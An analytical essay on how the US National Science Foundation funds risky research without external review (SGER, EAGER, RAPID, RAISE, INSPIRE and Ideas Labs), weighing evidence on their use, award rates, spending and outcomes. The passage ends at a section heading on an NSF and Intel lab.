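Wagner and Alexander see the success rate as some support for the view that NSF's panels were too conservative, because SGER funded good projects that panels might have refused. They also see it as a sign that program officers were still avoiding risk, because a riskier program would have had fewer successes. Both could be true if officers took more risks than panels did but fewer than they should have.

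The second conclusion does not follow from the 10% figure. The SRI team defined a high-risk project as one that would probably fail, or at least produce nothing worth publishing, so measuring caution requires counting failures. Wagner and Alexander do not say how many projects failed. With 10% of projects transformative, the officers could have been taking enormous risks, if the other 90% produced nothing, or being cautious, if the other 90% all produced solid, unexciting papers.

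The survey provides a better argument for their view. If two thirds of grantees found their results worth building on, most projects probably did not fail outright. Officers also spent much less on SGER than the rules allowed, which suggests they were cautious regardless of what the projects achieved.

Wagner and Alexander are inconsistent about whether success rates are a useful measure. Early in the article they warn that the share of good and bad outcomes in a high-risk program "might be an absurd measure", and that transformative results do not follow statistical regularities. Later they use the same measure to criticise the officers. The Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for changes in science funding, similarly argues in *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* that a true high-risk program should require most of its investments to fail. Officers could easily satisfy such a rule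 by choosing bad projects. An officer who can pick good ideas from a risky field should have more successes than one who picks at random, so a high success rate can also be a sign of good judgement.

It is unclear how anyone can pick such ideas in advance. Collins (2009), in *Investing in High Risk, High Reward Research*, testified to Congress as head of NSF's biology directorate that predicting which projects would be transformative was "challenging and imprecise at best". Applicants' judgments of their own work don't help much either. Wagner and Alexander found that researchers often did not realise how important their proposals were. The Good Science Project's *Three thoughts on "high-risk" research* quotes a survey in ecology whose respondents strongly agreed that asking for transformative research leads people to overstate the importance of their work.

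Wagner and Alexander therefore recommend relying on the program officer's judgement. They conclude that the most fruitful projects grew out of discussions between an officer and a researcher. But most SGERs began with such a discussion, so most of the failures must have too. SRI asked grantees when they first talked to the officer and how much the officer encouraged them, so it could have checked whether projects with more discussion did better. Wagner and Alexander report no such comparison.

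Their advice on whom to fund has the same problem. They found that transformative work was most likely to come from mid-career men exploring a new subfield and from early-career women with very promising ideas. The successes also more often involved one researcher borrowing methods from another discipline than researchers from several disciplines working together. These patterns may be real, but to use them, an officer would need to know how common the same features were among the projects that led nowhere.

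### No comparable study of EAGER

There seems to be no published study of what EAGER awards have achieved. NSF has made them since 2009, so the earliest have had as much time to produce results as most of the SGERs had when SRI studied them. One of the first EAGER awards paid for a prediction market in which participants would forecast where synthetic biology research was most likely to succeed. A later study examined INSPIRE, the forerunner of RAISE, but INSPIRE's awards were for interdisciplinary projects.

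The findings on SGER may not apply to EAGER. NSF modelled EAGER on SGER but moved urgent research to RAPID, and the EAGER awards that followed the NSF 2026 Idea Machine were on average more than four times the size of the average SGER. A grant of that size can support a student or a postdoc, so EAGER may be better for training than SGER was, but each failure also costs more.

A better study of EAGER is possible. Wagner and Alexander describe a 1999 evaluation of awards by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, in which experts rated how risky, novel and speculative the research in five grant programs was. The evaluators used a masked, randomised design to reduce bias. NSF could similarly give outside experts a mixture of EAGER and regular proposals from the same programs, with the labels removed, to learn whether officers use EAGER for riskier ideas. It could then compare the results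 of the funded projects, including how many produced nothing, and find out what became of the ideas it declined.

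## How much do program officers spend this way, and what holds them back?

Program officers have always spent much less on internally reviewed exploratory grants than NSF allows. A 2001 review put SGER at about 0.6% of NSF's operating budget, though officers could have spent 5%. That estimate fits NSF's spending from fiscal year 1990 to 2006, when it put $284 million into SGER, about $17 million a year, while its annual budget grew from roughly $2 billion to more than $5 billion.

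Spending rose after EAGER and RAPID replaced SGER in 2009. In its merit review report for fiscal year 2016, NSF (2017) counted an average of 575 small awards a year from 2009 to 2014, up from 408 a year in the last five years of SGER. In fiscal year 2016 it made 663, worth about $102 million, or $154,000 each. The average award ranged from $97,000 in geosciences to $224,000 in biology and in the mathematical and physical sciences. These figures combine EAGER with RAPID, which had a lower ceiling, so the average EAGER award was probably larger.

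### Is 5% the right yardstick?

The 5% figure carried over to the new programs, EAGER and RAPID. Lang (2024), in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, recalls that Arden Bement, NSF's director in 2009, urged program officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on the two. Lang finds that together they stayed below 3% of NSF's budget even in 2020, when NSF made hundreds of RAPID awards for COVID-19 research. Lang has an interest in the matter because he runs the Experiment Foundation, a non-profit that makes small research grants, and his essay is also an appeal for donations.

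NSF's own counts support him, though, and show that the agency can't have come near 5% in 2020 or 2021. NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023) lists 283 EAGER and 118 RAPID awards for 2021. At the maximum sizes then allowed ($300,000 for EAGER and $200,000 for RAPID), they would have cost $108 million, about 1.2% of the $8.7 billion Congress gave NSF for its programs. The same calculation for 2020 gives at most 3.6%, or about 2.4% if awards averaged the same size as in 2016.

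But Lang makes the shortfall look larger than it is by dividing by NSF's whole budget, which also pays for telescopes, research ships, fellowships and instalments on older grants. Program officers couldn't turn that money into small awards. The $102 million spent in 2016 was about 1.4% of the whole budget but 2.7% of the $3.8 billion that went to new research projects. The second measure is closer to the "budgets" Bement was talking about, and by that measure officers were a little over halfway to 5%. "Up to 5%" also sounds more like a limit than a target.

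The decline since then is harder to explain away.

| Fiscal year | EAGER proposals | EAGER awards | EAGER award rate | Award rate, all NSF proposals | RAPID awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 681 | 493 | 72% | 23% | 176 |
| 2018 | 666 | 498 | 75% | 24% | 216 |
| 2019 | 454 | 323 | 71% | 27% | 142 |
| 2020 | 510 | 427 | 84% | 28% | 869 |
| 2021 | 375 | 283 | 75% | 26% | 118 |

EAGER awards fell by 43% in four years. Proposals fell by 45%, so awards fell because officers received fewer proposals, not because they became stricter. Nearly all of the drop in awards came from two directorates. Engineering went from 176 EAGER awards to 53, and Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), which funds most of NSF's AI research, went from 129 to 59.

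### Why most EAGER proposals succeed

NSF funds 75% of EAGER proposals, compared with 26% of all proposals. SGER's rate was similar, at 76% in fiscal year 2005. EAGER's rate overstates an applicant's chances because NSF does not count concept outlines as proposals, so the rate leaves out everyone whom officers turned away before the proposal stage. If officers invited one outline in three and then funded 75% of the resulting proposals, only a quarter of the people who asked would get a grant, about the same as in an ordinary competition.

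The award rate therefore depends heavily on when officers turn people away. According to NSF, EAGER's award rate was 90% or more from 2010 to 2013, then fell to 86% in 2014, 79% in 2015 and 68% in 2016. NSF received unusually many proposals in 2015 and 2016. Officers may have become more selective, or they may have turned away fewer people at the first conversation and more after they had submitted proposals.

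A sharper example comes from 2021, when six directorates, including Engineering and CISE, funded 248 of their 263 EAGER proposals (94%). Subtracting these from NSF's totals shows that the rest of the agency funded only 35 of 112 (31%). The ideas sent to those other units were probably not so much worse. A themed call that let many people submit before a program officer had screened their ideas could produce a gap this large.

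### Why officers don't make more of these awards

The oldest explanation, which NSF's task force gave in 1980, is that nobody rewards an officer for taking risks. The reasoning still seems sound, because colleagues notice when a funded project fails but not when an officer turns down a project that would have led to a breakthrough. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the same rules apply across NSF and officers in different directorates still behave differently. The Directorate for Mathematical and Physical Sciences made about 20% of all NSF awards in 2016, but only 4% of the EAGER and RAPID awards since 2009. CISE made 16% of all awards and 28% of the EAGER and RAPID awards over the same periods. Some of this may reflect the subjects, since a mathematician with an unusual idea may need time more than money, but local habit and the attitude of division directors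 probably matter too.

Another explanation is that small awards come out of the same budget as reviewed proposals, so each one displaces a proposal that a panel liked. In 2021, NSF turned down nearly 1,500 proposals, requesting $1.7 billion in total, that were rated at least as high as the average funded proposal. An officer who makes an EAGER award has to pass over some of these applicants, and some of them will complain.

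Yet officers have tended to use small grants less when money was easier to get, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if competition were the main obstacle. NSF funded 30 to 34% of proposals during the 1990s, according to its review for fiscal year 2000, and SGER was tiny throughout. EAGER was near its peak in 2017, when the overall rate was only 23%, and shrank as that rate recovered. A handful of years can't prove much, but they suggest that demand from researchers matters at least as much as officers' reluctance. Researchers may seek these grants when regular proposals are less likely to be funded, and lose interest when the odds improve.

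Dropping deadlines may have had a similar effect. NSF attributes much of the fall in ordinary proposals after 2018 to directorates dropping their deadlines and accepting proposals year-round. Engineering's proposal total fell by 31% in 2019, and its EAGER awards fell by 45%. A researcher who can submit an ordinary proposal in any month has less reason to ask for an EAGER, but both numbers may have fallen for some other reason.

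The remaining possible obstacle is workload, but it is not obvious that EAGER grants take more work per dollar to award than ordinary ones. In 2016 the average new research grant came to about $500,000 over its life, so $1 million paid for two ordinary grants or between six and seven EAGER grants. About one in five ordinary research proposals succeeded, compared with about two in three EAGER proposals, so an officer had to handle roughly ten proposals to award $1 million either way. Ordinary proposals required outside reviewers and usually a panel. EAGER proposals required conversations, outlines and a written justification that rested on the officer's own judgement. Once awarded, EAGER grants took more work per dollar because there were three times as many projects to monitor.

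There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations. Lang, who wants the mechanism used more, calls the low use of SGER unexplained. NSF could publish the number of outlines each directorate receives and refuses, which would show whether officers are turning ideas away or receiving few of them.

### Should some officers do nothing else?

Lang thinks urging program officers to spend more this way has failed. He proposes that NSF instead have "Micro-ARPA" program managers whose only job would be to give out small, fast grants. The name refers to the Advanced Research Projects Agency, a defence agency known for giving its managers wide freedom to choose projects.

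The proposal would address several of the obstacles. A manager who makes no ordinary grants wouldn't have to disappoint applicants favoured by review panels, would get better at the job with practice, and would look idle if the money went unspent. Newcomers who don't know whom to approach could also find a dedicated manager easily.

Internal review depends on the officer knowing the field well enough to tell a strange idea from a bad one. But a manager who took ideas from all of engineering would know most of its subfields only slightly, and would have to consult the ordinary program officers or do without their knowledge. A researcher whom one officer refuses can now try another. If a few people controlled all the small grants, their blind spots and friendships would matter more.

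Lang's experience shows that small grants can be cheap to administer, but it is hard to apply to NSF. The Experiment Foundation made about 250 grants in three years with one half-time employee and a few dozen "science angels", scientists who choose projects for it. He expects it to overtake EAGER in number of grants in 2026 or 2027. But most of those grants are below $10,000, so all 250 together probably cost less than ten EAGERs at the old ceiling. He also relies on SRI's finding that one SGER in ten was transformative, which is weak evidence.

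Spending 5% of NSF's program budget this way in 2021 would have taken at least $327 million more. That is enough for about 550 ordinary awards, at an average of about $594,000 over three years. Shifting it would have reduced other researchers' chances only modestly, lowering the overall award rate from 26% to about 25%. The same money could have funded more than a thousand additional EAGERs at the full $300,000. Whether that would be a good trade depends on what EAGERs achieve, which nobody has measured. NSF could sensibly test this with a trial in one or two directorates, which would be much easier to reverse than a change across the agency.

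### More freedom and fewer people

The changes of 2025 and 2026 gave program officers more discretion on paper but also constrained them. NSF raised the ceilings for RAPID and EAGER awards to $300,000. Its December 2025 memorandum told staff that officers generally "have the technical knowledge and the expertise necessary" to make recommendations without the usual three or more reviews. The argument for EAGER is similar, but the memorandum applied it to the whole agency.

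But fewer officers are left to use this freedom. NSF had the equivalent of 1,540 full-time employees in fiscal year 2023, according to NSF (2024), and by the end of 2025 it described its workforce as "significantly reduced". The smaller staff affects internal review more than external review, because a panel brings in expertise that the staff lack. An officer who has taken over a departed colleague's program may not know its field well enough to back an untested idea alone.

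The order to commit as much money as possible by 30 September 2026 also had mixed effects. An EAGER needs no panel, so an officer can approve one late in the year. But committing $100 million would take at least 250 EAGERs or about 170 ordinary grants of average size, and the grants office has to process every award. EAGER has lost some of its speed advantage now that ordinary proposals need only two reviews.

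Another instruction in the NSF memorandum probably matters more. Officers must prefer standard grants, which NSF pays for in full at the start, to continuing grants, which it pays for year by year. An average three-year grant that once took about $200,000 from the first year's budget now takes nearly $600,000, so the same budget covers fewer new projects and competition increases. But the change also makes EAGERs relatively cheaper. A $400,000 EAGER used to take twice as much of the current year's budget as a new continuing grant, and now takes about a third less than a standard one. The memorandum also forbids across-the-board cuts to project budgets to fund more proposals, so officers can no longer fund an extra small award by trimming all the large ones.

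NSF's overall award rate fell from 29% in fiscal year 2023 to 19% in 2025, when NSF made 8,377 awards, according to Monmouth University's *The National Science Foundation (Special Edition of The Grant Advocate)*, which takes its figures from NSF's financial report. If researchers turn to EAGER when they can't get standard grants, demand should now be rising. Almeida (2026), writing on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, describes EAGER and RAPID as a "backup pipeline" for stalled standard proposals. NSF's rules forbid using EAGER this way, but a program officer short of time may find it hard to tell a new idea from an old proposal in eight pages.

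### Does senior sign-off cover EAGER and RAISE?

In August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which directs agencies to have senior appointees review discretionary grants (those where the agency chooses the recipient). As a result, NSF has added what its memorandum calls "final signoff by the NSF Chief Science Officer" after the division director agrees and before the grants office makes the award.

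The sign-off requirement probably applies to EAGER and RAISE, but NSF does not say so in the memorandum. The requirement appears in a paragraph on conference and workshop grants. However, NSF describes the sign-off as "still required", which implies that the rule already existed and was not created for conferences. EAGER and RAISE awards are also discretionary grants as the order defines them. It would be odd for NSF to require sign-off for a $50,000 workshop but waive it for a $400,000 EAGER or a $1 million RAISE. An applicant who needs certainty can ask the program officer.

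If the rule covers every award, one official would have to approve about 34 each working day at the 2025 volume. Most approvals would then be quick or delegated, and the rule would mainly affect the few awards that attract attention. An EAGER is harder to defend than an ordinary grant because the program officer has no outside reviews to cite when someone senior asks why NSF is paying for it. A cautious officer might therefore choose safer subjects or ask for an external review that the rules do not require.

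## How does RAISE work, and what did the test of its predecessor find?

RAISE pays up to $1 million over as long as five years for a project that crosses disciplines. Like EAGER, it needs only internal review. The main difference in procedure is that a researcher must persuade two program officers instead of one. NSF first tried this arrangement in 2012, in the program that became INSPIRE, and an outside firm later compared the projects INSPIRE funded with other NSF projects. The INSPIRE projects were riskier and more original, but there seems to be no published study of whether they achieved more.

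### What a project must show

NSF requires a RAISE project to meet three conditions. Its scientific advances must lie largely outside any single program or discipline, so that it needs substantial funding from more than one. It must promise "transformational advances". Its likely discoveries must lie at the boundaries between disciplines, where ordinary review might miss them. NSF excludes projects that could fit another type of proposal or that continue well-established practices.

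The researcher starts with a concept outline, as for an EAGER, and needs written approval from at least two program officers before submitting a proposal. A single email is enough if it names two officers who considered the outline together. The proposal must explain why RAISE suits the project better than regular review does. The project must fit the subjects of at least two programs well enough for them to fund it, but no single program should be able to accommodate it. NSF staff judge the project's interdisciplinary and transformative potential as part of its intellectual merit.

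The project description in a RAISE proposal can run to the usual 15 pages, compared with eight for an EAGER. Researchers at several universities must apply through one of them, which passes money on to the others. If NSF declines a proposal, the applicants cannot ask for reconsideration.

RAISE awards cannot be renewed, whereas EAGER holders can apply for renewal through full external review. The difference is probably small in practice, because a RAISE team can still submit an ordinary proposal to continue its work, and outside reviewers would judge either application.

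The $1 million limit is also less generous than it looks. Over five years, that comes to $200,000 a year, the same as a two-year EAGER at the $400,000 limit that NSF set in December 2025. At an overhead rate of 55%, about $645,000 would be left for research. A postdoc at $90,000 a year and a graduate student at $60,000, perhaps one in each discipline, would use that up in a little over four years, leaving nothing for equipment or travel. NSF has kept the $1 million limit since the 2012 pilot, while US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40%.

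NSF can also use a Dear Colleague Letter to invite RAISE proposals on a chosen topic. Applicants should then find it easier to get a second officer's support, because several programs have presumably agreed in advance to share the cost.

### Two officers instead of one

The RAISE rules do not say that the two officers must come from different disciplines. NSF was stricter with INSPIRE, requiring interest from two program directors in "intellectually distinct NSF divisions or programs" and telling applicants not to name senior managers. For RAISE, NSF relies on the funding condition, which refers to "more than one program or discipline". Read literally, that wording could allow two officers from neighbouring programs in one division, though they would struggle to argue that ordinary review would overlook a project so close to their usual work.

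The second officer partly makes up for the lack of external review. An officer who wants to help a friend has to persuade a colleague whose budget is also at stake. Each officer can also check the part of the project that the other doesn't know well. This matters more for RAISE than for an EAGER, because no single officer is likely to understand all of an interdisciplinary proposal. The two programs also share the cost, so each loses less if the project fails.

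The drawback is that either officer can stop the project. Suppose a researcher could approach four suitable officers, and each had a 30% chance of saying yes, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one supporter, enough for an EAGER, would be 76%, but the chance of finding the two needed for a RAISE would be only 35%. The real gap is probably smaller, because officers who see the same outline will often agree about it. Even so, an idea that only one officer supports can't get a RAISE.

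Requiring two officers to agree brings back some of the caution that RAISE is meant to avoid. A project that combines biology and mathematics in a new way may still look routine to a specialist in either field. Specialists on a panel can make the same mistake, but two officers can at least discuss the idea with each other and with the researcher before anyone writes a proposal, and they need only each other's agreement.

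The need for two officers can also cause trouble after the award. Abt Associates' questionnaire for INSPIRE grantees, *Transformative and Interdisciplinary Research*, lists difficulties that include communicating with several program directors from different disciplines and language barriers between researchers.

### From CREATIV to RAISE

NSF announced INSPIRE in February 2011, in its budget request for fiscal year 2012. It was responding partly to a National Academies report on barriers to interdisciplinary research, and partly to researchers' complaints that proposals crossing the usual boundaries were not properly considered. In a later request to Congress, NSF said it wanted to help program officers overcome "pressure toward funding of safe, conventional, disciplinary choices". This aim is hard to reconcile with NSF's advice to applicants, which denies that merit review is too conservative.

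NSF made the first 40 awards in fiscal year 2012, under the name CREATIV. They totaled almost $30 million and generally received only internal review. In 2013, NSF renamed this route INSPIRE Track 1 and added two others. Track 2 offered up to $3 million over up to five years. For the Director's INSPIRE Awards, program officers nominated single researchers from the Track 1 submissions, and NSF's director made the final choice.

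Both new routes involved some external review, by what NSF called a Blue Ribbon Panel. NSF was apparently willing to let its staff decide on $1 million without outside advice, but not on $3 million. It also planned to give the new routes most of the money. Of the $63 million it requested for fiscal year 2014, $23 million was for Track 1, $35 million for Track 2 and $5 million for the Director's awards, and it expected Track 1's share to fall to about a quarter in the following two years.

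Researchers first sent a letter of intent, and an INSPIRE management team decided whom to invite to submit a proposal. NSF expected about 90% of inquiries to end at that stage and most invited proposals to win awards. If NSF was right, fewer than one inquiry in ten led to a grant, compared with roughly one in four ordinary NSF proposals. But a letter of intent takes much less work than a proposal, so many of these inquiries may have been casual.

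INSPIRE was still running in late 2015, when NSF posted a new Dear Colleague Letter for it. Research featured on NSF's INSPIRE news page around then included controlling a heartbeat with light, modifying cells to slow the growth of brain tumours, and an unusual way of removing salt from water.

NSF added RAISE to its *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* in the edition that took effect on 30 January 2017. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policy Newsletter* (2017) described it as "a follow on to the NSF INSPIRE pilot program". RAISE kept the main features of INSPIRE's Track 1: the $1 million limit, internal review and the need for two program officers. It has no equivalent of Track 2, so a team that needs $3 million has to seek other funding. RAISE will probably outlast the current edition of the guide, because the draft of the edition that NSF deferred still included it.

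RAISE is a type of proposal, whereas its predecessor, INSPIRE, was a program with its own money. In 2012, NSF's central office for integrative activities supplied $12.4 million of INSPIRE's $29.1 million, mostly to match what the research directorates put in. The average award was about $730,000, of which the directorates paid about $417,000. If two programs split the directorates' share evenly, each paid a little over $200,000. The rules for RAISE mention no matching money. Without it, two programs splitting an award of the same size would each pay about $364,000, or 75% more.

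The matching money could matter as much as the review procedure. NSF had described it as a financial incentive for program officers to support bolder work. An officer who funds a RAISE project still has to find a partner and defend an unusual choice, but may get no matching money.

### The blind comparison

NSF hired Abt Associates, a research company, to find out whether INSPIRE was working as designed. The firm called its work a formative evaluation, which is a study of how a program is running, done to help improve it. The study's director presented the results at a conference in Chicago in November 2017.

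Earlier published studies of high-risk programs had looked at how innovative the research turned out to be several years after the award, according to Bobronnikov's *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire* (2017). Abt instead asked whether INSPIRE attracted and chose more original projects. It matched INSPIRE grantees with researchers funded by NSF's other interdisciplinary programs or jointly by ordinary programs.

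Abt then recruited subject experts to score 50 short summaries drawn from the funded proposals of both groups. At least one expert scored each summary, without knowing which group it came from. The INSPIRE projects scored significantly higher on risk and originality. The two groups scored similarly on how interdisciplinary they were.

This is better evidence than anything in SRI's study of SGER, because Abt had both a comparison group and judges with no stake in the answer. The INSPIRE projects probably didn't seem riskier just because they crossed disciplines, since the comparison projects did too. The INSPIRE grantees also had similar careers and publication records to the other researchers, so the difference doesn't seem to come from the kind of scientist who was funded.

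The sample was small, though. With 25 summaries in each group, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, with the average project in one group outscoring about 79% of the projects in the other. INSPIRE projects could therefore have been moderately more interdisciplinary without the study detecting it. Some summaries may also have had only one judge, so a few lenient or harsh judges could have affected the results. Bobronnikov does not give the scores, the number of judges or the size of the differences. NSF's public list of its evaluations does not include the study, possibly because the earliest date on the list is December 2019.

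The survey that Abt ran alongside the comparison is weaker evidence because researchers rated their own proposals. INSPIRE grantees rated theirs as more original, riskier, more likely to overturn accepted thinking and more interdisciplinary than other researchers did. The experts agreed about risk and originality but saw no clear difference in interdisciplinarity. The grantees may have noticed something that a short summary left out, but they had also won their grants by arguing that their work was boldly interdisciplinary and had probably come to believe it.

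Most INSPIRE grantees had not tried to get the same research funded through ordinary review, because they did not expect to succeed. As with SGER, this does not show that panels would have turned them down. Abt also asked grantees whether they had held back riskier ideas from INSPIRE that they thought NSF would not fund. Bobronnikov does not report the answers, which would show whether researchers thought NSF was still cautious.

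The experts found the comparison projects, which had come through NSF's other routes, about as interdisciplinary as INSPIRE's. This casts some doubt on NSF's rationale for RAISE, which is that ordinary review, even when two programs share it, may miss discoveries at the boundaries between disciplines. The study supports a route like RAISE more as a way to fund riskier ideas than as a way to fund interdisciplinary ones.

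### Did NSF staff choose the riskier projects?

Bobronnikov concludes that internal review "was effective in selecting high-risk, high-reward projects". The study doesn't quite show this, because Abt compared only projects that had won funding. INSPIRE invited researchers to send in bold ideas, and those who responded probably sent bolder ones than they would have sent to an ordinary program. If NSF staff had then chosen the winners at random, the funded projects would still have been riskier than the comparison group. They could have been riskier even if staff had preferred the safer ideas among the inquiries.

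To separate the two effects, Abt would have needed to include ideas that NSF turned down. This was probably feasible, because NSF had tracked the inquiries from INSPIRE's first year and developed software to sort them by scientific content. Experts could have scored a random sample of the refused inquiries along with the funded projects. Higher risk scores for the funded projects would have shown that staff were choosing riskier ideas, while the same or lower scores would have shown that the effect came from the invitation.

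The answer affects how NSF should run RAISE. If the invitation made the difference, NSF would need to advertise for bold proposals, as it did with INSPIRE, and a standing entry in a long rulebook may not attract them. It could also get some of the benefit by announcing a similar call and sending the proposals to outside reviewers. If the staff's choices made the difference, internal review is worth keeping even without the publicity.

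The language of the proposals may also have influenced the experts. INSPIRE applicants knew that NSF wanted unusual ideas, so they had good reason to stress how unusual theirs were, while applicants to ordinary programs had reason to sound reliable. If the summaries kept some of that language, the experts would have scored how the research was presented as well as the research itself.

### Did the riskier projects succeed?

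A study of how projects were selected can't show whether they were any good. Experts would rate a perpetual motion machine as highly original and very likely to fail, so officers who picked such projects would do well in a comparison like Abt's. So would officers who picked brilliant ideas that were unlikely to work. The study supports the "high-risk" part of Bobronnikov's conclusion but not the "high-reward" part.

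It was also too early to look for rewards, because NSF made the first awards in fiscal year 2012 and some of the projects could still have been running when Bobronnikov presented the results in 2017. Studying selection gives an answer within a few years, while the agency can still change the program. The same method would work for EAGER, and Bobronnikov suggests that any program supporting research could adapt it.

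NSF had also told Congress that it would collect data on the results of INSPIRE and other awards, and consider whether a rigorous study of their impact was feasible. It intended to "determine failure targets for high-risk research", which would have given it a way to tell whether its officers were taking enough risks. NSF's public list of evaluations contains no study of what INSPIRE or RAISE projects achieved.

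Such a study would need many more projects than Abt's did, because breakthroughs are rare. Suppose 5% of ordinary projects and 10% of INSPIRE projects led to one. With 25 projects in each group, the expected number of breakthroughs would be about one for the ordinary projects and two or three for INSPIRE, and chance could easily reverse that order. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require more than 400 projects in each group, and NSF made only 40 awards in INSPIRE's first year. Evaluators could use fewer projects if they measured something more common, such as highly cited papers or projects that produced nothing. They would also need to look at the whole range of results, because a program that takes risks well should have more failures and more breakthroughs than an ordinary one, and the two could cancel out in an average.

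## How does an Ideas Lab turn a workshop into grants?

EAGER and RAISE start with a researcher who already has an idea. For an Ideas Lab, NSF chooses a problem and then people to work on it, and those people devise projects together at the workshop. Outside experts still judge the ideas, but they do so in the same room as the people proposing them, after helping to improve the ideas.

### People before projects

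An Ideas Lab begins with a call for participants on a chosen topic. Individuals apply, rather than teams or universities, and submit a project description of at most two pages, with no budget or list of references. NSF appoints two panels of subject experts. A selection panel advises on whom to invite, and an Ideas Lab panel assesses the projects that come out of the workshop. NSF bars members of both panels from receiving research money through that lab or collaborating on its projects.

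In its call for a 2024 lab on protein design, *Ideas Lab* (2024), NSF asked applicants more about themselves than about their ideas. They had up to 200 words to suggest an approach to the problem and 400 to describe their professional background and expertise. Another 600 were for four questions about how they work in a team, how they explain their subject to outsiders, how they would cope with intense work among strangers, and what they hoped to gain.

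Applicants therefore don't have to defend a strange idea to get in, but someone with a brilliant idea and an awkward manner may never get to present it. Unsuccessful applicants receive a panel summary that explains the criteria, but no individual reviews.

Professional facilitators run the workshop. *Ideas Lab* (2014), an article published by the Computing Research Association (CRA), describes a lab in Atlanta in October 2013, where 29 people hoped to win a share of $3 million to $5 million for research on using large data sets to improve teaching. The article is by Knowinnovation, the company that facilitated the lab, so it is partly an advertisement, but it gives a clear timetable. Participants spend most of Monday getting to know each other. On Tuesday they explore the problem, often with talks by experts and people with a practical stake in it. Groups may not form until the middle of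 Wednesday, and they split and re-form over the next two days. On Thursday each group presents its rough project, and the other participants criticise and try to improve it. On Friday the teams make ten-minute pitches.

The Ideas Lab panel then writes a consensus report on every project. Within 7 to 14 days, program officers decide which teams to invite to submit full proposals, and with the division director's agreement they may invite all or none. Invited teams have two months to write their proposals. Program officers review the full proposals together with the Ideas Lab panelists and, "as appropriate", other outside experts. A team that later wants to renew its grant must go through full external review.

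### From British sandpits to NSF

The format comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, which called its workshops sandpits. According to CRA, EPSRC conceived them in 2003 (2004 in some accounts), and Knowinnovation helped with the early design. NSF held its first Ideas Lab jointly with EPSRC in 2009, on uses of synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and organisms. It later ran labs on photosynthesis, the nitrogen cycle, visualising biological data, and the evolutionary tree of all living things. The US National Institutes of Health and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, have also hired Knowinnovation to run such workshops.

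In January 2014 NSF (2014) invited applications for labs on undergraduate science education, citing the "IDEAS Factory model", named after EPSRC's program. Funding for the labs has varied widely. In its *Ideas Lab* call for a practical quantum computer, NSF offered $5 million to $15 million over five years for no more than two awards. For a lab on underwater technology, it set aside $8.2 million for five to eight awards of $750,000 to $1.5 million. Even the smallest of these awards would be two and a half times the $300,000 limit on EAGER awards that applied until December 2025.

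### A week on the origin of life

The best-documented lab took place in September 2016 at a hotel in Maryland, where NASA and NSF brought scientists together to find new ways of studying how life began. Freeland's *Assessment of the 2016 Origins IdeasLab* gathers recollections from people in every role. Charles Liarakos, the NSF program director who led the organisers, thought the field was stuck between two camps, one holding that metabolism came first and the other that RNA did. He wanted to change how projects were both developed and reviewed. He saw Ideas Labs as NSF's equivalent of DARPA, the US defence research agency, because they could direct a small share of NSF's money to very risky work.

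Planning began well over a year before the event. The two agencies and Knowinnovation selected 30 scientists, and 29 attended. The organisers cared more about commitment to interdisciplinary work than about reputation, and the group was younger than the field as a whole. Five mentors, four facilitators and six program officers joined the scientists.

The program officers opened by telling participants to throw away any ideas they had brought. One scientist with a strong record of winning grants offered to do whatever the officers wanted if they would say what it was, and an officer replied that they would have told people if they knew. The officers then kept their distance to avoid steering the teams, so they had to rely on the mentors to notice when somebody was being steamrolled.

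Five projects won funding, worth $8,910,667 in total.

| Subject | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| An ancient biosphere based on sulphur | NSF | $2.24 million |
| Whether life could evolve in liquids other than water | NSF | $1.97 million |
| Early metabolic pathways that relied on helper molecules | NASA | $1.00 million |
| Groups of molecules on surfaces that could begin to evolve | NASA | $2.50 million |
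| How cells came to build proteins from genetic instructions | NASA | $1.20 million |

The list of awards includes 21 scientists, all from institutions that sent someone to the workshop. If all 21 attended, 72% of the participants won a share of the money. Getting one of the 30 places was probably harder than winning money at the workshop, just as most unsuccessful EAGER ideas probably fail at the outline stage. Freeland does not give the number of applicants, so we can't calculate an applicant's overall chance of funding.

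The mentors finished their formal reviews in January 2017, and the NSF grants began on 15 July, ten months after the workshop. Several winners complained about the wait, because they could not prepare their research groups without knowing when the money would come. The uncertainty was worst at small colleges. One participant said they could not move a graduate student from teaching to research without finding someone else to teach.

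### What changes when the reviewers are in the room

Mentors at an Ideas Lab can raise an objection while a team is developing its project, and the team can answer it or change the project within days. An ordinary panel reads a finished proposal, and the applicants learn of its objections along with the decision. Mentors can also ask what an unclear sentence means instead of guessing. This should help interdisciplinary projects in particular, since a mentor who doesn't know one of the fields can ask a participant who does.

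Under NSF's rules, the workshop typically also includes anonymous peer review, with comments from participants and the Ideas Lab panel. But participants talk to the mentors all week, and the mentors know whose idea they are judging. A confident speaker has an advantage that would matter less in a written proposal.

Mentors are also less independent than ordinary reviewers. A mentor who has spent five days improving an idea may well want it to succeed. The same mentor can shape a project, help write the report that recommends it, and review the full proposal. NSF can bring in outside reviewers who did not attend, but the rules do not require it to. Freeland's diagram of the 2016 lab shows an "independent NSF panel" but not what it did.

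Relying on a few mentors can also create a new kind of conformity. One participant in 2016 told Freeland that the best way to produce a fundable proposal was to follow the mentors' feedback "even if you didn't agree with it". Researchers also tailor ordinary proposals to reviewers' tastes, but they have to guess what those tastes are. Following the mentors' advice may make projects bolder if the mentors are more open-minded than a typical panel, but otherwise the lab will more quickly reproduce the caution it is supposed to avoid.

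The mentors of the 2016 lab were also unhappy with their role. None had understood that they would become a formal review panel, and the facilitators had not known that the mentors would switch from helping to judging midweek. Knowinnovation said the switch, if it happens at all, comes after the final presentations at other labs. One mentor thought not knowing might have helped relations with participants at first, but others felt the organisers kept changing what they had to do.

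Conflict-of-interest rules made matters worse by barring the mentors from working on the projects they had helped to create. The bar is sensible, since mentors could otherwise steer money to themselves, but it asks good scientists to spend a week on ideas close to their own research, review the proposals months later, and then stay out of the projects. One of the five refused to consider doing it again and another was unsure. If the best candidates refuse, the quality of review will fall, and an Ideas Lab already has only a handful of reviewers.

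### The NSF and Intel lab

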